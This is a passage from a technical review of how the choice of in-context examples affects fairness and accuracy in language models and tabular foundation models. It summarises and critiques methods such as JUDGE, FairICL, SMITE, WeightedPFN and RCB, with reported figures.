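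The evidence for amplification comes from comparing the most biased result across random draws with and without examples. Drawing different examples makes the results vary more, which tends to raise the maximum even if the average stays the same, so a higher maximum doesn't show that examples make a model more biased on average. For instance, if the gap averages 4 points in both conditions, with a standard deviation of 1 point without examples and 3 points with them, the largest of ten results would typically be about 5.5 points without examples and 8.6 with them. The higher maximum still matters to a developer who will use a single fixed prompt, because the examples in that prompt might be a bad draw.

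For the third finding, Guo and colleagues examined the errors of OPT-6.7B, an old model from Meta. With examples, it recognised sadness in 88% of the sad sentences about women but 42% of those about men, and it labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men as fear. Without examples, it recognised sadness more often in sentences about men (68%) than in those about women (52%), so the examples evidently changed how it treated the two sexes. However, Guo and colleagues chose this model because its results varied most, and the gap with examples is close to the model's largest in any draw, 47 points. Its average recall gap with random examples was 18 points.

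### A trained prefix as a remedy

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy, ReBE (Remind with Bias-aware Embedding), that does not change the selection rule. It puts a short sequence of trained vectors, called virtual tokens, before the prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors, to minimize a weighted sum of two losses. One rewards correct answers. The other pulls together the model's internal representations of sentences that express the same emotion about different sexes, and pushes apart those that express different emotions about the same sex. "He feels happy" should therefore end up closer to "she feels happy" than to "he feels sad".

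The second loss can't be used alone. When Guo and colleagues trained GPT-J-6B on only that loss, the average recall gap fell from 15 points to 2, but accuracy fell from 84% to 26%, about the same as random guessing among four emotions.

With both losses, ReBE lowered the largest recall gap by between 2 and 15 points in all eight combinations of model and rule tested, usually with little loss of accuracy. The average recall gap fell by about 3 points. The tests covered only the two models with the largest accuracy gaps under each rule, and extreme results are partly luck, so some of the improvement might have appeared without ReBE.

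Changing the selection rule worked at least as well as adding ReBE. For OPT-6.7B, adding ReBE to random selection reduced the largest recall gap from 47 to 32 points, while accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. A prompt with equal numbers of women and men reduced the gap to 33 points with 80% accuracy, and DPP reduced it to 27 with 87% accuracy. Adding ReBE to DPP reduced the gap further, to 25 points. ReBE also requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who controls the prompt can change the selection rule.

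### Separating the rule from the pool

A retriever can produce unbalanced prompts because its pool is unbalanced or because similarity search favours one group. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, separated the two causes in a test of image captioning. Their pool had 538 pictures of men and 267 of women, and the test set had 1,065 of each. They counted captions that gave the wrong gender and subtracted the error rate for women from the rate for men, so a negative score means the model made more errors about women.

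With no examples, Phi-3.5-vision, a small model from Microsoft, scored −0.1 points. The score was −1.0 with eight random examples, −0.8 with equal numbers of women and men, and −1.9 with only men. The two versions of similarity search, one comparing images and the other comparing images with captions, scored −2.3 and −2.4. Similarity search was about as biased as using only men, although a gap of 2.3 points is only about 24 captions in 1,065. On three of the other five models, similarity search had little additional effect.

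Xiang and colleagues then discarded pictures of men until the pool was balanced and ran both searches again. Balancing the pool removed part of the bias, but for three of the six models, retrieval from the balanced pool still did worse than deliberately balanced prompts.

A developer who chose selection rules by caption quality would have missed these effects. CLIPScore, a standard measure of how well a caption matches its image, varied by at most 0.67 across all the ways of choosing examples, on averages between 25 and 35. The effect also depended on the task, because the mix of women and men in the examples made almost no difference to the gap in errors when the models answered questions about pictures, a task that didn't require them to mention anyone's gender.

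### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Switching from random selection to similarity search changes at least three things at once: how relevant the examples are, how often each answer appears and how often each group appears. Any of these can change the predictions. When Xu and colleagues increased the share of medical images in the prompt that showed disease, keeping the total number of images constant, the models' rate of positive diagnoses rose almost in proportion. A retriever that picks more positive cases for one group than another can therefore widen the gap between the groups, even if relevance has no effect on fairness.

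An extra comparison could separate these effects. Suppose the eight records nearest a loan applicant include six women, five of them approved, and two men, both approved. To match this mix, a developer could build a second prompt from the randomly chosen records of five approved women, one refused woman and two approved men. Any difference between this prompt and an ordinary random one comes from the mix of groups and answers, and any difference between it and the nearest eight comes from relevance. Another random prompt, with six women and two men but no control over the answers, would show how much of the difference due to the mix comes from the groups alone.

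None of these studies included such a matched prompt. Aguirre and colleagues restricted similarity search to the query's own group, which fixed the mix of groups but let the answers vary. The captioning study balanced the pool of examples but didn't control which ones were retrieved from it. FADS changes the groups, the answers and the available cases together, so we can't tell from its results which change mattered.

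A comparison can still show which rule leaves the smallest gap for a particular model, pool and task. For that, the test cases should resemble the ones the system will be used on. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* found that in-context methods looked 36% to 138% fairer on test sets with equal numbers of each group and outcome than on realistic ones. The biographies, tweets and captions all came from balanced test sets. Balancing matters less for gaps in true positive rates, which in principle don't depend on how common each group or outcome is.

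The test also needs enough people in the smallest group. If a model's true positive rate is about 80%, measuring the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 500 people with a positive outcome in each group. The biographies met that standard, with 500 women and 500 men in every occupation. The smallest ethnic group in the glaucoma test probably had less than a tenth as many patients.

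## Trials of selection rules designed for fairness

A developer can also choose examples to make predictions fairer. Researchers have tried two main approaches. The first is to pick examples that reveal little about which group people belong to. The second is to test candidate prompts on people whose outcomes are known and keep the prompt with the best mix of accuracy and fairness.

### Hiding the protected attribute

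*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tested the first approach on the tabular foundation models TabPFNv2, TabICL and TabDPT. These models can take thousands of labelled rows as input at once, so selection mostly means deciding which rows to leave out. Five of the eight datasets came from a 2018 census survey of Alabama. The others covered diabetes, German credit risk and the attractiveness of celebrities in photographs. The protected attribute, the characteristic that predictions shouldn't depend on, was gender in six datasets, race in one and age in one.

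Their most successful rule keeps only the rows whose protected attribute is hard to predict from the other columns. To find them, it uses conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers and makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For gender and a rate of 95%, the steps are:

1. Set aside 20% of the data, with everyone's gender recorded, and split it in half.
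2. Train a classifier on the first half to estimate p̂, the probability that a person is a woman.
3. For each person in the second half, calculate the error |s − p̂|, where s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.
4. Find the threshold τ that 95% of these errors don't exceed.
5. For each remaining row, put "woman" in the prediction set if 1 − p̂ ≤ τ, and "man" if p̂ ≤ τ.
6. Use the row as an example only if its set contains both.

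If τ is 0.8, the rule keeps rows with p̂ between 0.2 and 0.8 and drops a row with p̂ = 0.9. By this formula, raising the rate to 99% would increase τ and keep more rows. The paper's text describes the opposite effect, so anyone reusing the method should check whether a higher rate keeps more rows or fewer.

On the Adult dataset, the rule cut TabPFN's demographic parity difference from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points and its gap in true positive rates from 8.8 to 3.9. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%. The table shows TabPFN's averages over the other eight datasets, calculated from the published results. Both gaps are in percentage points.

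| Example rows | Accuracy | Parity difference | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9% | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 76.9% | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Correlations removed | 77.0% | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Hard to predict (by logistic regression) | 76.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Hard to predict (by TabPFN) | 76.0% | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Kenfack and colleagues call the gains from group balancing marginal, which overstates them. Balancing reduced the parity difference on three datasets, by at most 0.13 points, and increased it on four. The theory of selection on inputs would suggest this result, because most of these datasets probably already have similar numbers of women and men, and choosing rows by gender alone doesn't change how the other features relate to the answer.

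Keeping the rows that were hard for TabPFN to predict reduced the parity difference on seven of the eight datasets. About four-fifths of the total reduction came from Alabama incomes (from 14.2 to 8.9 points) and celebrity photographs (from 14.5 to 10.0). On the eighth dataset, public health insurance, the difference was already small, and the rule raised it from 1.8 to 2.1 points and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.6%.

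Kenfack and colleagues also checked whether the rule hides gender. TabPFN predicted gender with 51% accuracy from the selected Alabama income rows, compared with 77% from random rows. On the insurance data, its accuracy in predicting gender fell from 91% to 43%, but the predictions about insurance became no fairer. Hiding gender can reduce a gap only if the model's use of gender, or of features linked to it, was causing that gap.

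The rule also creates a statistical problem. If the records include labels that reveal gender, such as "husband" and "wife", the rule will drop nearly everyone with such a label. These people then have almost no chance of inclusion, a near-violation of positivity, and the model has to predict their incomes from those of other kinds of people. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to having fewer rows, but losing nearly everyone of certain types probably contributes.

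Removing the features' correlations with gender backfired. The method uses linear regression to predict every other column from gender, then subtracts the part that gender predicts. Suppose half the people are men, and men work 4.3 hours a week more than women on average. The method subtracts 2.15 hours from every man's figure and adds 2.15 to every woman's. The averages now match, but a 40-hour week becomes 37.85 hours for a man and 42.15 for a woman, so the decimals reveal each person's gender.

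After this treatment, TabPFN could recover the protected attribute with 100% accuracy on all eight datasets. Its parity difference when predicting Alabama incomes rose from 14.2 to 26.8 points. Treating only the example rows, not the new cases, cut its accuracy at recovering gender to 54% and made its income predictions fairer than they were with untreated rows.

### Selecting examples through a learned concept

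Language models are usually given far fewer examples than tabular models, so the choice of each example matters more. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (Bhaila, Van and colleagues, 2024) introduces FairICL, which learns a representation of a fair version of the task, then selects real examples that fit it.

FairICL first creates 30,000 synthetic Adult records in which income is unrelated to sex. For each record, it picks an income label at random and fills in most of the other features one at a time, drawing each value from real records that match the choices so far. It then assigns a sex at random and chooses a relationship and marital status to go with it.

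Next, FairICL adds ten new tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B and puts them at the start of prompts built from the real and synthetic records. It trains only the embeddings of these tokens to make the correct answers more probable. In the Bayesian account, the tokens represent the hidden task that the examples are evidence about. FairICL then scores each real record by how probable the tokens are after the model has read it, keeps the 100 highest-scoring records and draws four of them at random for each query.

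Bhaila and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Adult records, 250 for each combination of sex and income, and averaged the results of five runs. With Llama 2 13B, the parity difference was 8 points, compared with 14 for random examples and 13 for balanced ones. The gap in true positive rates was 3 points, compared with 11 and 10. Accuracy was 75.7%, almost the same as with random examples (76.0%).

The synthetic records were essential, because without them the same procedure gave a parity difference of 16 points. They also had to keep the useful links between income and features such as education. When Bhaila and colleagues drew every feature at random, Llama 2 7B's parity difference was only 1 point, but its accuracy was 59% on a test where guessing would score 50%.

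### Searching for the fairest prompt

Halim, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Let The Jury Decide*, took the second approach and tried out examples on the model itself. Their method, JUDGE, first sets aside a "jury" of 100 or 200 labelled records. The jury has equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome, and the records within each combination are as varied as possible. JUDGE also reduces the rest of the pool to a varied subset containing 3% of its records, or 7% for the smallest dataset.

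It then tries each remaining record as the only example in the prompt, has the model predict the outcome for everyone on the jury, and calculates

score = (1 − ω) · accuracy − ω · parity difference

where ω sets how much fairness counts. The record with the best score becomes the first example. JUDGE tries all the others alongside it, adds the best, and continues until it has five or ten. With about 1,000 candidates and a jury of 200, choosing five examples takes about a million predictions, but the same prompt then serves every query.

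The tests covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B, all now old. Two datasets were about income: Adult, and a census survey from 2018. The others were COMPAS, which is used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend, and a set of law students' records used to predict who passes the bar exam. Fairness meant parity between women and men for income, and between racial groups for the other two. Here are the parity differences with five examples, averaged over the four models:

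| Examples | Adult | 2018 census survey | COMPAS | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.9 | 13.5 | 21.5 | 29.6 |
| Balanced by group and outcome | 29.3 | 11.7 | 23.0 | 35.9 |
| FairICL | 20.8 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 28.6 |
| Clustering-genetic search (FCG) | 14.3 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 15.7 |
| JUDGE | 11.3 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.1 |

JUDGE had the smallest parity difference of the eight methods tested in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. On every dataset, its average accuracy was 2 to 3.5 points higher than that of random examples. FairICL improved on random examples by only 1 to 4 points, although three of its designers also worked on this study. Halim and colleagues suggest that examples chosen with a Llama model may not suit models with other designs.

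JUDGE and FCG, the two methods that score examples by the model's own predictions, did best by a wide margin. Picking the five records that scored best individually worked much worse, so the combination matters. It is less clear that JUDGE's step-by-step search is needed, because the study did not compare JUDGE with a random search that tested as many prompts.

Balanced prompts increased the parity difference on Adult for all four models and lowered their average accuracy from 74.5% to 67.7%. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, but about half the examples do when prompts are balanced by outcome. This selection on outcomes misrepresents the true rate. On the bar exam, which most students pass, balanced examples cut Llama's accuracy from 90% to 66%.

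In *SMITE*, Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025) argued that the validation set should resemble the people about to be judged, so their method repeats the search for each batch of 20 people. For each person in the batch, SMITE retrieves the 15 most similar training records of people of the same sex. The nearest record stands in for the person because its outcome is known. The 20 stand-ins form the validation set, and the other retrieved records are candidate examples.

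SMITE starts with one example per person, the second-nearest neighbour. It tests each person's examples separately on the stand-ins, finds the person whose examples do worst and adds that person's next-nearest neighbour. It also tests all the examples together, and after ten rounds it keeps the combined set with the lowest error, defined as the average of the error rate and the parity difference.

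Chhikara and colleagues tested SMITE on Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4o mini. On Adult, the average parity difference was 24 points with random examples, 19 with each person's nearest neighbour of the same sex, and 16 with SMITE. Choosing nearest neighbours, without any search, achieved more than half of the improvement in fairness. Accuracy was about 75% with either SMITE or nearest neighbours. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, nearest neighbours didn't help, and SMITE reduced the parity difference from 22 points to 19.

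The paper misprints one of its main results. It reports that SMITE cut Llama's combined error on Adult from 0.246 to 0.148, but 0.148 is the parity difference alone. The paper's formula gives a combined error of 0.195.

The small validation set also makes the search noisy. If 10 of its 20 people are women and 10 are men, changing one prediction moves the parity difference by 10 percentage points. With JUDGE's smaller jury, which has 50 people from each group, changing one prediction moves it by 2 points.

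### Training for fairness instead

A developer who can choose the model may not need a special selection rule. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built fairness into pretraining. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 small synthetic tables. In each table, a randomly chosen column served as the protected attribute.

FairTFM's network has two outputs, one predicting the answer for a new case and the other predicting its protected attribute. Training improves both outputs but reverses the signal that the second sends back to the rest of the network. This pushes the network towards internal representations that are useful for the answer but contain little information about the attribute. Developers mark the protected column in the example rows and don't need to supply that attribute for new cases.

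The main test had 120 tasks, made by combining five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight US states. These are the averages for some of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity difference | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost (conventional) | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| FairTFM, mild setting | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, strong setting | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
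| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 6.9 |

Some of FairTFM's lower accuracy comes from its small network. On ten of the tasks, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues compared FairTFM with an ordinary model that had the same basic design and training budget. The mild version of FairTFM was about as accurate as the ordinary model, and fairer.

Selecting hard-to-predict rows reduced TabPFN's average parity difference by a quarter and lowered accuracy by less than one point. FairTFM's mild setting reduced parity difference by 36% compared with TabPFN-2.5 and lowered accuracy by four points. The tasks were different, and the main FairTFM experiments didn't include the selection rule, so these figures don't show which approach is better.

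FairPFN, the last model in the table, aims to make predictions that would stay the same if a person had belonged to the other group and everything caused by group membership had changed too. On the Adult and law school data, *FairPFN* (2025) compared the model with a reference method that had access to these alternative versions of each person. The average difference from the reference predictions was 0.02 for FairPFN and 0.03 for predictions made without the protected column, so FairPFN's special training added little on these datasets.

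Ordinary TabPFN also learns from synthetic data with known causes. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested whether this protects it from a skewed sample by removing 70% of the people in a chosen subgroup, such as women in Adult who worked long hours. When the resulting 500 example rows replaced 500 rows from the full data, TabPFN's parity difference rose from 16 to 23 points and its accuracy fell from 86% to 81%. Logistic regression's parity difference rose by a similar amount, from 13 to 21 points.

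On the law school data, removing minority students with high test scores reduced TabPFN's parity difference from 19 to 15 points, so a small parity difference does not show that the sample is sound. Liu, Khalil and Goel say the removals depended on outcomes as well as features. But the subgroups they name are defined by features, so it is unclear which kind of selection they tested.

### Optimizing a score or correcting a sample

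None of these methods estimates an inclusion probability. Group balancing is the closest to a survey correction, but it aims for equal numbers of examples from each group, regardless of the group's share of the target population. JUDGE and SMITE, like FCG, keep the examples that score best on a validation set, whether or not those examples are representative of the target population.

A search can find examples that offset a bias from pretraining, which is an advantage over weighting. It also works with a deterministic retriever and doesn't require the developer to know how the pool was collected.

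The disadvantage is that the result depends on the population in the validation set. Suppose a prompt leads a model to predict a high income for 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners, among both women and men. On JUDGE's jury, half of each sex are high earners, so the model predicts a high income for 50% of each and has a parity difference of zero. In the 30,000 Adult records that Bhaila and colleagues used for training, 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. On those records, the same model would predict a high income for 39% of men and 27% of women, a difference of 12 percentage points.

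Survey weights, which none of these studies tried, could help here because the jury's score is ordinary arithmetic and can use weights, even though the prompt can't. The developer would weight each combination of group and outcome by its share of the target population, and repeat the search with new weights if the population changed. Weighting a jury's 50 women to match Adult's mix would reduce their effective sample size to about 31.

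However, the developer would first have to decide what to equalize. In Adult, even a perfect model would have a parity difference of 20 points, so a model must get some incomes wrong to reduce it to 5.5, as the hard-to-predict rule did. With the weighted score, JUDGE would also favour prompts that sacrifice accuracy for parity. With the balanced jury, equal error rates and parity are compatible.

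Pursuing parity alone can leave a classifier no better than guessing. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) used TabPFN to generate synthetic data and trained a classifier on it. Without a fairness constraint, the classifier's AUC on Adult was 0.846. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so guessing scores 0.5. When the generator enforced demographic parity, the AUC fell to 0.489. JUDGE and SMITE reduce this risk by including accuracy in their scores.

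Changing the model is also risky. With random examples, the parity difference on Adult was 18.5 points for Llama and 39.4 for Gemma. Telling the model to be fair reduced Mistral's difference on the bar exam from 18.7 points to 2.3, but raised Llama's on Adult from 18.5 to 29.9. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore repeat the search.

Differences between test populations also make published results hard to compare. Kenfack and colleagues compare TabPFN's 85.7% accuracy on Adult with the 76.0% that Bhaila and colleagues reported for Llama 2 13B. But half the people in the Llama test had high incomes, compared with about a quarter of the full dataset. Always predicting a low income would score 50% on the Llama test and about 75% on the full dataset, so the ten-point gap doesn't show that TabPFN is better at the task.

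### Missing or unlawful group labels

The methods differ in whose group membership the developer has to know.

| Method | Labelled records needed | Is the new person's group needed for selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | The example pool | No |
| Hard-to-predict rows | A fifth of the data, in the published test | No |
| FairICL | The training records | No |
| JUDGE | At least the jury | No |
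| SMITE | The example pool | Yes |
| FairTFM | The example rows | No |

SMITE would probably be the hardest to defend where the law forbids a lender to consider sex, because the examples depend on the sex of the applicants being judged. The hard-to-predict rule needs the fewest labels relative to the number of examples it can use, but it relies on a classifier for protected attributes, which Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge could be unlawful in some countries. They stress that they use the classifier only to measure uncertainty, and never use its predictions for training or for measuring unfairness. But the classifier still determines which rows the model receives, so its predictions of people's gender or race indirectly affect the decisions.

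Missing labels can also bring selection bias back. The 95% guarantee in conformal prediction depends on the people with recorded labels being like those without. If people who disclose their ethnicity differ from those who don't, the threshold will be wrong for the rest of the pool, and the rule may keep rows that reveal ethnicity or drop rows that don't. A lender with no group labels can't use any of these six methods as designed, and it can't calculate the parity difference to find out whether it needs one.

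## Experiments that weight or resample examples by inclusion probability

Searches such as JUDGE look for examples that lead to good predictions, regardless of each record's probability of being sampled. Survey corrections use that probability to weight or resample the records. A few experiments have tried these corrections, or similar methods, on models that learn from in-context examples. The most complete test used a tabular model.

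### Teaching a tabular model to use weights

Xia and colleagues built their weighted attention into TabPFN-3.5, a recent tabular foundation model, and named the result WeightedPFN. They used the weighting in every attention head, giving each example row a weight of one divided by its inclusion probability.

TabPFN-3.5 had not been trained with weights, so Xia and colleagues trained it further on 12,800 synthetic tables. They generated complete data for each table, deleted some entries, and gave the model only the rows that were still complete. In 80% of the tables, a row's chance of staying complete depended on its answer, sometimes together with its inputs. In 10% it depended on the inputs alone, and in the other 10% it was the same for every row. Some weights came from the true probabilities and others from estimated or deliberately distorted ones, which should prepare the model for imperfect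 weights. The training took about half an hour on one GPU.

The tests used 110 real datasets with numerical answers and 156 with categorical answers. Xia and colleagues deleted entries from four-fifths of each dataset under the same four kinds of rule, kept the remaining fifth intact for testing, and repeated this so that each fifth served once as the test set. They estimated the inclusion probabilities from the variables still recorded for every row, as an analyst would have to in practice. In the table, error is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

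| Inclusion depended on | Error, TabPFN-3.5 | Error, WeightedPFN | Accuracy, TabPFN-3.5 | Accuracy, WeightedPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and answer | 0.583 | 0.547 | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 0.585 | 0.554 | 75.8% | 79.3% |
| Inputs only | 0.467 | 0.474 | 83.7% | 83.5% |
| Nothing (random) | 0.448 | 0.458 | 84.3% | 84.2% |

The theory of selection predicts this pattern. When examples are selected by their inputs, the relation between inputs and answers stays intact, so weighting doesn't improve a flexible model. Weighting can help if selection depends on the answers, because this distorts the relation and the right weights can restore it.

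Random deletion gives a rough benchmark for how well TabPFN-3.5 does without selection bias. Its accuracy was 8.5 points lower than this benchmark when selection depended on both inputs and answers, and WeightedPFN recovered 5.5 of those points. When selection depended only on the answer, accuracy was 8.4 points lower, and WeightedPFN recovered 3.5. For numerical answers, WeightedPFN recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance under either selection rule. These fractions are approximate because the rules may have left different numbers of complete rows.

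Good weights can matter more than the choice of model. LightGBM, a conventional method that accepts weights, was less accurate than TabPFN-3.5 when examples were deleted at random (81.4% against 84.3%). But when selection depended on both inputs and answers, weighted LightGBM was two percentage points more accurate than unweighted TabPFN-3.5.

### Why adding weights to a finished model did little

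Xia and colleagues also separated the effect of the weights from the effect of the extra training. These are the accuracies on the datasets with categories:

| Inclusion depended on | Neither | Weights only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and answer | 75.7% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 75.8% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 79.3% |
| Inputs only | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

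Adding correct weights to the attention of TabPFN-3.5, which had been trained only on unweighted data, had almost no effect. In a single attention head, the weights would change the average exactly as the formula specifies. But TabPFN-3.5 has many layers, and its later layers were trained on unweighted attention patterns. It probably needs training on weighted patterns to use them correctly. The same is likely true of a language model.

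The table also shows that most of WeightedPFN's small loss under selection on inputs came from training, because it was present even when the trained model ran without weights. For numerical answers, training raised the error from 0.467 to 0.473. The weights, which in theory reduce precision when they are unnecessary, added only another 0.001.

One test did show a benefit from weights without training. Xia and colleagues used the models to choose the best treatment for each person, with data from 78 randomised experiments, mostly clinical trials. They scored each set of choices by its expected average outcome, in standard deviations. In one version of the task, the model learns to predict which treatment each patient received, and patients who did well get larger weights. Without those weights, the model has no information about which treatment worked. TabPFN-3.5 scored 1.33 without weights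 and 1.39 with them, and WeightedPFN scored 1.42. In the other six versions of the task, WeightedPFN's lead over the unweighted model was at most 0.02.

None of these tests compared groups of people. Xia and colleagues measured prediction error, accuracy and the value of treatment choices, so their results can't show whether weighting makes predictions fairer. In the lending example, the retriever favoured approvals only in group A, and correct weights would remove the 25-point gap between the groups. If it had favoured approvals equally in both groups, correct weights would lower both approval rates and the gap would stay at zero. A fairness test would need to make selection depend on the answer more strongly in one group than in the other.

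### Weighting demonstrations inside a language model

Three years before WeightedPFN, language-model researchers had already tried giving some demonstrations more attention than others. *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* calls its method WICL (Weighted In-context Learning). It looks for weights that help the model predict the demonstrations themselves:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every demonstration.
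2. Hide one demonstration's answer and record the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, using the rest of the prompt.
3. Do this for each demonstration and average the results to get a score for the current weights.
4. Try three values for the first demonstration's weight, keep the one with the best score, and move on to the next demonstration.

The three values were 0.8, 1 and 1.2 when WICL rescaled the attention weights, and 0.9, 1 and 1.1 when it rescaled the keys. The tests covered eight text classification tasks and five models of 355 million to 13 billion parameters, all very small by current standards. With eight demonstrations, average accuracy across the models and tasks was 64.7% without weights, 67.1% with rescaled attention and 69.6% with rescaled keys. Each result is an average over 100 random draws of demonstrations, so luck in the choice of examples is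 unlikely to explain the gain.

These weights measure how useful an example is to the model. The study drew its demonstrations at random with balanced labels, so all records with the same label had the same chance of inclusion, and inverse probability weighting would have given them equal weights. WICL gave them different weights, which depended partly on position. Demonstrations at the start of the prompt tended to get more weight than those in the middle, although position was unrelated to the chance of inclusion.

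The range of weights is also too narrow for many survey corrections. The largest attention weight WICL allowed was 1.5 times the smallest, whereas a refused application in the lending example needs three times the weight of an approved one. Rescaling the keys isn't equivalent to survey weighting, yet it improved results about twice as much as rescaling the attention directly.

WICL is more like the searches for fair prompts, except that it optimises accuracy and needs no separate validation set. On film reviews, with eight demonstrations, a model with 1.3 billion parameters was 64.9% accurate without weights and 76.5% accurate with WICL's weights. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the search chose the weights using a validation set of 100 extra labelled reviews.

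### Retrieving from a resampled pool

Resampling the pool of examples avoids the need to weight them inside the model. *IM-Context* (Nejjar, Ahmed and Fink, 2024) tested resampling on problems with numerical answers, such as estimating age from photographs, where some answers are much rarer than others.

They began by asking how many similar examples to retrieve. If a model does no better than average the answers of the *k* nearest examples, its expected squared error is

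(y − ȳₖ)² + σ²/k + σ²

where y is the right answer, ȳₖ is the average of the *k* answers and σ² is the noise in each. More examples shrink the middle term. For a rare answer, they eventually increase the first term, because the search runs out of similar cases and starts to return common ones. Suppose a pool has few people over 85, and the photographs nearest to that of a 90-year-old show people aged 88, 93, 89, 78, 74 and 71, in that order. The average of the first three is exactly 90, but the average of all six is 82.

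The error for rare answers therefore falls at first and then rises as the context grows. Nejjar and colleagues found this pattern in tests on real data with a small GPT-2-style transformer that another team had trained on synthetic functions. For common answers, extra examples did little harm. This is a reason to keep the context short when the pool is skewed, even if more examples would fit.

Nejjar and colleagues built a second pool to find more examples with rare answers. In this pool, the number of records with each answer was inversely proportional to that answer's frequency in the original. For each query, they usually retrieved the same number of neighbours from each pool. They compared this with other strategies on six tabular datasets. The table gives the average root mean squared error for "common" answers, which had more than 100 training records in their range, and "rare" answers,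 which had fewer than 20.

| Examples retrieved from | Common | In between | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 1.41 | 1.99 | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| Inverse-density pool | 2.93 | 2.24 | 3.13 | 2.79 |
| Both pools | 1.72 | 1.95 | 3.31 | 2.34 |

Using both pools reduced the error for rare answers by 11% but raised it for common ones by 22%. The inverse-density pool alone reduced the error for rare answers slightly more but doubled it for common ones. Using both had the lowest overall error only because the test sets had roughly equal numbers of cases across the range of answers. If 90% of real cases had common answers, 8% had answers in between and 2% had rare ones, the overall error would be about 1.8 with both pools and 1.5 with the original pool.

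This method deliberately selects examples based on their outcomes. It corrects the pool for a target population in which every answer is equally common, but distorts it for the population the pool came from. The method may still be worthwhile if we judge errors on rare cases to be more serious.

The age estimates show a similar trade-off. On AgeDB, a dataset of about 12,000 training photographs, the GPT-2-style model had an average error of 7.8 years for rare ages, compared with 9.2 for the best earlier method. Part of its advantage over methods trained directly on the photographs came from its pretrained image embeddings, since an ordinary small network with the same embeddings had an error of 9.0 years. On IMDB-WIKI, which has about 190,000 photographs, the better of the two in-context models for rare ages cut the error for those ages from 21.0 to 16.3 years. But its overall error was 9.0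 years, compared with 7.2 for the best conventional method.

### Skewed pools in text classification

Later work on language models found that resampling helped less than expected. In *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made pools in which the most common class had up to 100 times as many records as the rarest. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic and reviews by rating, and the test sets had equal numbers of records from each class.

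With eight examples, average accuracy across six selection methods fell from 56.4% with a balanced pool to 45.1% with the most skewed one. Copying records from rare classes until every class was the same size raised it only to 46.3%. Choosing equal numbers of examples from each class lowered it to 42.5%. Gao and colleagues suggest that copies add no information and that equal numbers force out the most relevant examples. With four or more classes, most examples in an equal mix must come from classes other than the correct one.

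Their own method, RCB (Reweighting with Conditional Bias), multiplies each record's similarity score by a number before the retriever picks the top *k*. It starts from the importance ratio, which compares how common a case is in the target population and in the pool:

P_target(x, y) / P_pool(x, y) = w + β

Here w is the class's share of the target divided by its share of the pool. β corrects for differences within the class, which w does not. For example, if a pool has only ten business articles and all are about banking, a larger w will bring more banking articles into the prompt but none about shipping.

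The true distribution within each class is unknown, so RCB searches for the β values, one per class, that give the fewest errors on a small balanced set of labelled cases. This makes w + β an adjustable bonus for each class, and the search keeps any value that improves accuracy, whether or not it matches the importance ratio. The retriever still picks the top *k* deterministically. RCB therefore uses a formula from survey correction but chooses the values by optimisation, much as WICL does.

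The table shows accuracy with 16 examples:

| Selection method | Balanced pool | 100:1 pool | 100:1 pool with RCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 39.9% | 51.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.9% | 48.7% | 52.8% |

RCB recovered all the accuracy that random selection lost to the skewed pool, but only 37% of what nearest-neighbour selection lost. A likely reason is that random selection loses accuracy mainly because the mix of classes is wrong, which reweighting can fix. Nearest-neighbour selection also needs similar records, and reweighting can't add them to a class that has very few. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 16 raised accuracy slightly but barely changed the loss from the skewed pool.

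Earlier studies found in-context learning fairly resistant to imbalance. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that imbalanced labels hurt it less than supervised training. *Beyond Performance* (2024) measured how strongly models favoured some labels and found that this changed little unless a label had one demonstration or none. These findings are compatible with the later ones, because a 100:1 pool will often leave the rarest class out of the prompt. In Gao and colleagues' tests, nearest-neighbour selection lost only four points of accuracy with a 10:1 pool.

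The test sets were balanced, as in *IM-Context*. If real queries were as skewed as the pool, a bonus for rare classes would create a bias.

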